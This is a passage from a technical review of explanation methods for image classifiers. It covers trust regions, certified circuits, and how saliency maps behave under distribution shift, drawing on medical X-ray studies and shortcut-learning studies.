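The search needs only the network's outputs. It samples up to $Q$ points in a cube and checks the fidelity at each. If they all pass, it tries a larger cube, usually twice as wide. If one fails, it uses that point to set an upper limit on the width, then tries a width between that limit and the last one that passed. After ten cubes, it returns the largest that passed. One version samples evenly, while an adaptive version takes more samples where it has already found low fidelity.

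This gives a probability, not a proof. Let $F$ be the share of the cube where fidelity is within a small margin of its worst value. With uniform sampling, the chance of finding such a point is at least $1-e^{-QF}$. For $Q = 1{,}000$ samples, this bound is over 99.99% if $F$ is 1%, but only about 1% if $F$ is one in 100,000. Nobody knows $F$ in advance, so the researchers estimate it from the same samples. In one artificial test, where the correct half-width was 0.1, one version of the search still averaged 0.117 with 10,000 samples per cube.

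That test also shows that the explanation's region narrows as the number of inputs grows. Near the origin, the function was the sum of its $d$ inputs, and the explanation was 0.75 times that sum. If every input rises by $w$, the error is $0.25\,dw$, which reaches the permitted 0.25 when $w=1/d$. An explanation that is equally good per feature therefore has a region 10,000 times narrower with 10,000 features than with one.

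The results on real data follow this pattern. Half-widths were mostly between about 0.06 and 2 for the tabular datasets. For ImageNet photographs, they were no more than about 0.000014 with LIME and 0.000008 with SHAP. One level of brightness in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so the regions around these photographs contain no other image that such a file can store.

Some of this may be due to poor explanations. Because LIME was slow on large images, the researchers fitted each ImageNet surrogate to only 10 altered copies instead of the default 5,000. They also had to adapt LIME to images with different superpixels. A better surrogate might have a wider region, but it would have to be hundreds of times wider to include even a slightly brighter photograph.

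Trust regions are more useful for tabular data. On a dataset of loan applicants with 23 features, LIME's regions were usually wider than SHAP's, but its fidelity at the explained applicant was often lower. For one applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at that applicant's own data, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had a small one. The method can thus show whether an explanation gives up accuracy at the explained input to apply over a wider region.

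Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested whether certified explanations could be reused. A few hundred of them covered more than 6,000 applicants, which cut model runs by about 80%. However, an applicant counted as covered even if only the most important 60% of their features lay inside the cube. When the threshold was 80%, the explanations covered almost nobody beyond the applicants they were computed for. Average fidelity for covered applicants stayed above 0.75, but this was measured rather than guaranteed, because the certificate doesn't apply to people outside the cube.

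Explanations recomputed for covered applicants shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, modestly more than the 77% for applicants outside the region.

For images, a cube in pixel space has the same weakness as a norm ball. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching an autoencoder's latent space instead. A hospital could also search over a few settings such as contrast and brightness, which would avoid the problem of high dimension. Both approaches would keep the same kind of guarantee and change only the space sampled.

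### Certified circuits

A second hospital changes the whole collection of images, so a certificate against changes to a dataset seems closer to what is needed. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) provides one for explanations that score training examples instead of pixels. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, first released in February 2026) provides one for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Like a decision set, it describes the network's behaviour on many inputs rather than just one.

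A standard method for finding a class's circuit uses example images to rank the neurons in each layer by their relevance to the class, then keeps the top fraction. The result can depend heavily on the examples. The certified version starts with 50 images per class, deletes each with a probability of 60%, and finds a circuit from the remaining images. It repeats the deletion and search 1,000 times. The certified circuit includes a neuron if these runs show that it would appear in more than 95% of circuits found this way.

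The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 images. In 60% of the random selections that image is deleted anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. A certified neuron is missing from at most 5% of all selections, so it must appear in an unaffected selection at least $60\%-5\%=55\%$ of the time, which is still a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of selections are unaffected, and the guarantee is gone. In general, the guarantee covers $r$ edits as long as

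$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}-(1-\tau)\ \ge\ \tfrac12,$$

where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion. For these settings, the largest such $r$ is 1. As with pixels, a neuron can keep its majority and still miss the threshold next time, so the circuit found after an edit may be smaller.

One edit in 50 is far less than a distribution shift. The researchers therefore tested the circuits on four shifted image sets, and these results are measurements that the certificate doesn't cover. They switched off all neurons outside a circuit and counted how often the network still gave the circuit's class. For ResNet-101:

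| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Photographs that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| New settings, poses and weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects outside the ImageNet classes (ImageNet-O) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, with 27% to 42% of the neurons, compared with 40% to 70% for ordinary ones.

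These percentages are easy to misread as ordinary accuracy. The test for a crocodile circuit uses only images from the crocodile folder, so a circuit that labelled everything a crocodile would score 100%. The full network chooses among all the classes, which helps explain why part of it can score 94% when the whole scores 7%. In the last row, no ImageNet class is correct for the objects, so a score of 98% means that the circuits labelled them wrongly almost every time. A fair test would also count how often the crocodile circuit labels pictures of other things as crocodiles.

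The comparison between the two kinds of circuit is more informative, though a bias towards the circuit's own class would raise both scores. A majority vote over the same 1,000 selections gave results between the two, so the strict threshold accounts for part of the difference. The neurons it removed often responded to things that merely accompany the class, such as the hands and wrists in pictures of digital watches, and such features fail when the background changes.

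The size of the gain depends on the setup. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation instead of relevance, the certified circuits scored 36% on ImageNet-A, compared with 20% for ordinary circuits. On ViT-B/16, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about 2 percentage points on any image set.

More examples allow a stronger certificate. With 1,000 images per class and a deletion probability of 99%, the circuits are certified against 59 edits and still score higher than ordinary ones on all five image sets. The software can store and reuse each image's relevance scores, so 1,000 selections take only 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit. But 59 edits amount to about 6% of the images, and switching to a second hospital's data would replace all of them.

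## Saliency maps tested on shifted images

Certificates for saliency maps cover changes much smaller than a new scanner would make, so learning how maps behave at a second hospital requires experiments. Some experiments score the maps themselves on shifted images. Others, more practically, test whether people can use a map to notice that the network is wrong.

### Choosing regions by uncertainty

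In December 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* tested explanations that consist of a ranked list of image regions. The method cuts the image into superpixels and selects them one at a time, each time adding the one that raises an objective the most. The objective has four parts, which reward regions that the network is confident about, that are not redundant, that match the class and that matter as a group. The method has the same structure as an existing one called SMDL and changes only the confidence part, so any difference in the results should come from that change.

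The new confidence score doesn't use the probability that the network gives to its answer, because such probabilities often become unreliable under distribution shift. It measures how unusual the network's gradients are instead:

1. Add random noise to the network's weights. The noise in layer $\ell$ is $\alpha\,\sigma_\ell\,u(x)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal random number, $\sigma_\ell$ is the spread of the layer's weights and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The factor $u(x)$ grows as the image's hidden features get farther from the average of the training data.
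2. Run the noisy network on the image, and measure the length of the output's gradient with respect to the activity in each layer.
3. Repeat this several times and average the lengths, which gives a list $d$ with one number per layer.
4. Calculate how far $d$ is from the lists for training images, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$s=\sqrt{(d-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(d-\mu)}.$$

5. Rescale the distances in a batch of images to run from 0 to 1, and subtract them from 1 to get the confidence.

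Suppose the gradient lengths of two layers are uncorrelated in the training data, with averages of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. An image with lengths of 3 and 5 is two standard deviations above average in the first layer and average in the second, so its distance is 2.

Because of the rescaling, the most typical image in a batch always gets a confidence of 1, even if nothing in the batch resembles the training data. The paper also states that its greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. That guarantee holds only if adding a region never lowers the objective, but an extra region could make the gradients less typical and so lower the confidence part of the objective.

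The researchers explained the predictions of the bird classifier mentioned earlier for its original kind of photographs and for the related, transformed and animal-free ones. These are the average scores with a type of superpixel called SLICO. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion:

| Images | Insertion: SMDL | Insertion: new | Deletion: SMDL | Deletion: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
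| Original birds | 0.7251 | 0.7374 | 0.0272 | 0.0266 |
| Related birds | 0.5232 | 0.5558 | 0.0170 | 0.0163 |
| Transformed birds | 0.3682 | 0.3801 | 0.0176 | 0.0173 |
| No animals | 0.3109 | 0.3493 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |

The new method has the higher insertion score on every set, but the paper's claim that it closes the robustness gap is too strong. On related birds, its insertion score falls by 25%, compared with 28% for SMDL. On transformed birds, both scores fall by about half. The table has no margins of error, so small differences, such as those in deletion, may be due to chance.

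Another experiment used Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in everyday photographs. The rival method came from *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024), which adapts insertion and deletion to detectors by scoring an object's location and class together. The new method raised the insertion score in all eight comparisons but worsened the deletion score in seven; the exception was one of the two comparisons on transformed photographs. On unshifted photographs with SLICO, for example, insertion improved from 0.3512 to 0.3729, but deletion worsened from 0.0725 to 0.1256.

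### Falling confidence looks like a failing map

On the shifted bird images, the maps scored much worse on insertion but better on deletion. A drop in the network's confidence could cause both changes even if the quality of the maps stayed the same.

Insertion averages the network's own class score, so it shrinks when the network becomes less confident. Let the network give the complete image a probability of $p$, and let $c_k$ be the fraction of $p$ that it recovers once the top $k$ of $d$ regions are visible. Then

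$$\text{insertion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}p\,c_k=p\,\bar c,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the fractions. Suppose a network is 90% confident about a clear photograph and 60% confident about a noisy copy. If a map restores 80% of the confidence on average for both, its insertion score is 0.72 for the clear photograph and 0.48 for the noisy one. If deletion leaves 10% on average, the deletion score improves from 0.09 to 0.06. Subtracting the deletion score from the original confidence, a variant that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes, doesn't solve the problem, because the result still falls from 0.81 to 0.54.

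This effect is large in practice. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, tested one pedestrian detector on two collections of driving footage, PIE and JAAD, with 300 pedestrians from each. The explanations came from D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. The correlation between a detection's strength and its deletion score was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. Strength here is the confidence multiplied by how well the predicted box overlaps the original one. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, divides the deletion score by the strength:

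| Footage | Confidence group | Strength | Deletion | Deletion ÷ strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | Middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

Judged by raw scores, the detector's most confident predictions appear to have by far the worst explanations. Dividing the scores by detection strength removes most of this pattern, but a gap between the two collections remains. Florez-Zela confirmed the gap by comparing only detections of similar strength. In the three middle bands of strength, deletion scores on PIE were 0.034 to 0.048 higher, which is more than chance would explain. This is some of the best evidence that a map's faithfulness can depend on where the network is used, but it comes from a single detector,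 and differences in pedestrian size or visibility might account for part of the gap. With EigenCAM, a simpler method, no band showed a significant difference.

The following measure is a proposal for comparing maps across populations, not a published method. It takes insertion minus deletion and divides by the confidence there was to win or lose:

$$N=\frac{\sum_i\bigl(\text{insertion}_i-\text{deletion}_i\bigr)}{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-f(b_i)\bigr)}.$$

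Here $f(x_i)$ is the class score of image $i$ and $f(b_i)$ is the score of the blank or blurred canvas, which must be the same for insertion and deletion. If $f(b_i)=0$ in the example above, $N$ is $(0.72-0.09)/0.9=0.7$ for the clear photograph and $(0.48-0.06)/0.6=0.7$ for the noisy one, so the drop in confidence does not change $N$.

A random ranking gets an $N$ of about zero, because restoring regions at random and deleting them at random produce the same mixture of partly visible images. This baseline is useful because some published maps are no better than random. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested heat maps on images of semiconductor wafers. For one convolutional network, the heat maps had a deletion score of 0.544, while random pixels scored 0.508. For a small vision transformer, the heat maps scored 0.221 and random pixels 0.480.

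Adding up the differences before dividing avoids the instability that Florez-Zela found in a normalised score when the detector responded weakly, but it gives confident images the most weight. The measure also relies on a shift scaling all the scores equally. If noise makes a network's confidence drop sharply as soon as anything is masked, $N$ will change even for a perfect map, so it would be wise to compare images of similar confidence as well.

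The tables in the December 2025 study don't include the network's confidence on complete images, so readers can't calculate $N$ from them. But the denominator is the same for two methods that explain the same images, so insertion minus deletion is enough to rank them. By this measure, the new method beats SMDL in all eight comparisons with superpixels on birds. In object detection, it wins only on transformed photographs and loses most of the other comparisons.

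The ratio of deletion to insertion gives a rougher check that works across different sets of images. If only confidence falls, both scores shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. For SMDL, deletion is 3.8% of insertion on the original birds, 3.2% on related birds, 4.8% on transformed birds and 8.2% on photographs without animals. Lower confidence could therefore explain the whole fall in insertion on related birds. Something else also changed on photographs without animals, although it's hard to know what a good map would show when the right answer isn't among the classes. These ratios are only a rough guide because the deletion scores are so small.

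### Wrong predictions at a new hospital

Even a perfectly faithful map can accompany a wrong prediction. *PhaseWin* (2026) explained photographs that networks had misclassified, and for one network a greedy region search reached an insertion score of 0.68 for the wrong class. *Less is More* (2025) looks for the regions that would switch such a prediction to the correct class. This can help diagnose a known mistake, but it requires the correct label, which a hospital doesn't have when a new scan arrives.

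The hospital would like the map itself to show when the prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria published the most thorough test of this idea so far, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, in November 2026. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about 12 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

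They summarised each map by how strongly it concentrates on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

If the chest fills half of the image and gets 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

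The researchers fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

- At a new hospital, maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest.
- When a network flags a finding, the map is more concentrated on the chest if the flag is correct than if it is a false positive.
- Adding enrichment to the network's confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect. The networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals, but the thresholds they had learned at the NIH did not transfer. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 caught less than 1% of the patients with fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at the NIH.

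The first hypothesis held only for DenseNet-121. Its enrichment hardly changed over all findings together, but its Grad-CAM maps were significantly less concentrated on the chest for five of six individual findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and never more concentrated. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A hospital could thus use maps to notice that its images differ from the training data, but it couldn't tell from the change in the maps whether the predictions had become less reliable.

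For the other two hypotheses, the researchers measured how often a score ranks a correct flag above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence margin is how far the network's output is from its threshold:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121: confidence margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121: enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| ViT-B/16: enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
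| DenseNet-121: gain from adding enrichment | 0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16: gain from adding enrichment | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Enrichment was close to useless everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and there it made the combined error detector worse. The researchers had fitted this detector on NIH patients, using the margin, the agreement between predictions for a scan and its mirror image, and enrichment. Predictions with concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often at the NIH, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi the relationship was reversed. Refitting the detector on labelled scans from Hanoi corrected this but produced no clear gain.

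The reversal probably comes more from the mix of findings than from the maps themselves. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart are always concentrated and maps for thickened lung lining are always spread out. At a hospital where the heart flags are mostly right and the lining flags mostly wrong, concentration will seem to predict correctness. If another hospital has the opposite error pattern, concentration will seem to predict errors there. In the study, enrichment for a typical single finding performed close to chance at both the NIH and the Hanoi site, with scores of 0.51 and 0.53 for DenseNet-121.

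In Hanoi, keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the largest margin lowered the share of false positives from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from these maps. In DenseNet-121, averaging over the grid of the last layer leads directly to the output. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map for this kind of network is proportional to a grid $M_c$ that satisfies

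$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=HW\,(z_c-b_c),$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, $z_c$ is the class score and $b_c$ is a constant. The map only shows where the evidence in the score comes from. A confident false positive needs strong evidence too, and that evidence is usually in the chest.

This is a large and careful study, with about 11,000 flags per network in the main tests. Its estimates are precise enough to rule out a gain above 0.011 from a detector fitted before deployment. LIME and SHAP, which the researchers ran on up to 500 X-rays per site, gave similar results. But enrichment is a crude measure, because a map that highlights the heart when the disease is in a lung counts as fully plausible. DenseNet-121's maps also concentrated on the chest for over 97% of flags, right or wrong, so few maps could be suspicious by this measure. Other measures, such as disagreement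 between saliency methods, might work better. The researchers didn't test how radiologists would use the maps, but they did compare how well each located disease. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's map was inside the diseased area 58% of the time, while radiologists marked a point inside it 89% of the time.

Confidence can also be unreliable when images shift. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) adjusted two networks' confidence to fit Stanford data, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The adjustment made both networks more confident in their wrong predictions. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) report that confidence does not reflect some kinds of change in a network's hidden features. Their error detector combines confidence with a measure of how typical those features are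 for the predicted class. It matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on shifted images, with the largest gains on natural shifts. Hospitals that want more than confidence to detect errors may therefore find hidden features more useful than heat maps.

### Better maps without better generalisation

Some researchers have hoped to improve accuracy under shift by training networks to use the relevant parts of an image. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks that do so are also more accurate under shift. They started with artificial images in which the network had to count crosses, and a box in the corner revealed the answer during training. The test images reversed the box's position. An ordinary network relied on the box and got nearly every test image wrong. Training that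 moved attribution away from the box also corrected the predictions.

They then tried X-rays. In one task, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and in the test data most came from the other. In another task, the shortcut for pneumonia was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers tried several kinds of training that discourage a network from using anything outside a region of interest, and trained each network ten times. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. Overlap compares the gradient map with the region of interest, and 1 would be a perfect match:

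| Training | Hospital shift: AUC | Overlap | View shift: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Background pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Same hidden features with and without background | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the region (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For the hospital shift, shuffling the background gave the highest AUC without improving the maps. For the view shift, GradMask produced the best maps, but its network performed no better than chance. The network with the highest AUC had a slightly lower overlap than the ordinary network. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation.

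Changing how the networks are trained is a strong way to test the link, but the result has several possible explanations. The shortcut may lie inside the region of interest, where this kind of training can't remove it. A filter that the network learned inside the region can also respond to similar patterns outside it. Or the maps may be wrong about what the networks used. The region for the hospital task was just a circle that left out the edges of the image, so overlap with it is weak evidence of good medical reasoning. The researchers also warn that their datasets were small and their shifts unusually severe.

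### Small samples and suggestive patterns

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, reports another negative result, but it is much weaker evidence. The networks' average F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.72 on their own collections of leaf photographs to 0.44 on other collections. If the networks failed because they relied on the background, their Grad-CAM maps might be brighter near the image border when they were wrong. Paul checked 12 predictions, six correct and six wrong. The average border score was 0.875 for the correct predictions and 0.765 for the wrong ones, and the difference was not significant ($p=0.46$).

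A sample this small could hardly have produced a significant result. Pairing each of the six correct predictions with each of the six wrong ones gives 36 pairs, and at least 31 of them (86%) would have to differ in the same direction to reach significance at the 5% level. The confidence margin in the chest X-ray study ranked only 61% to 69% of pairs correctly. The border is also a poor stand-in for the background, since a leaf can reach the edge of a photograph. With only 12 predictions, the unexpected direction of the difference could easily be chance too, though Paul argues that it is a more basic problem than the sample size.

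In the same study, Paul ran a more informative test of the background by blacking out everything except the leaf and retraining the networks. The average F1 score rose by 0.066 over 36 comparisons, just short of significance ($p=0.06$). This suggests that the background hurts performance somewhat, which the heat maps did not show.

The most favourable case for saliency maps comes from Zhang and colleagues, also from November 2026. DenseNet-121 was slightly better than another network, ResNet-50, at detecting collapsed lungs in Stanford X-rays, with an AUC of 0.935 compared with 0.914. At the other hospital system, ResNet-50 did better, with 0.836 compared with 0.810. To find out why, the researchers looked at Grad-CAM maps of DenseNet-121's most confident predictions. In 15 of 18 true positives and all eight false positives, the map concentrated on the upper right lung. ResNet-50 had only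 four confident false positives, and its maps for true positives were more spread out.

The researchers suggest that DenseNet-121 had learned a shortcut. Doctors often insert catheters on the right side of the chest, which sometimes collapses a lung, so collapsed lungs in the Stanford data may be more common on that side. This is plausible, but the researchers only illustrate the idea and call the evidence suggestive. They don't report where the collapsed lungs were. If 15 of the 18 were in the upper right lung, the maps of the true positives were correct. The shortcut is meant to explain a difference between the networks, but that difference is uncertain because the margins of error overlap at both sites. A direct test would be to cover the upper right lung in the eight false positives and see whether the network's predictions change.

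*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses averaged maps for a similar purpose, to study changes over time. The researchers trained networks to classify American yearbook portraits as male or female and tested them on portraits from later years. Their large convolutional network lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy, while a small network with no built-in spatial structure lost 7. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the convolutional network's average map narrowed to two bright spots at the eyes. They conclude that precise features like these are the first to go out of date. But the changes they describe are in hairstyles, clothing and image quality, and they didn't cover or alter the eyes to test whether accuracy depended on them.

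These suggestive findings are compatible with the unfavourable result from Chapagai and colleagues. In both X-ray studies, maps of false positives looked much like maps of true positives, so a doctor looking at the map for a single scan would have had no warning that the prediction was wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw the possible shortcut only when they looked at 26 maps together. A pattern across many maps can give researchers a hypothesis to test.

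Some newer methods compute statistics over many saliency maps instead of relying on people to look through them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) records how much attribution falls on each labelled part of many images, and found reliance on shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses correlations between attribution profiles for a whole dataset to locate shortcuts, including ones that people cannot see.

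*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argued that maps may not expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that explanations contain a significant amount of information about such shortcuts, and proposed a way to measure it. Both could be right, because a person looking at a set of maps may not see information that a program can extract from them.
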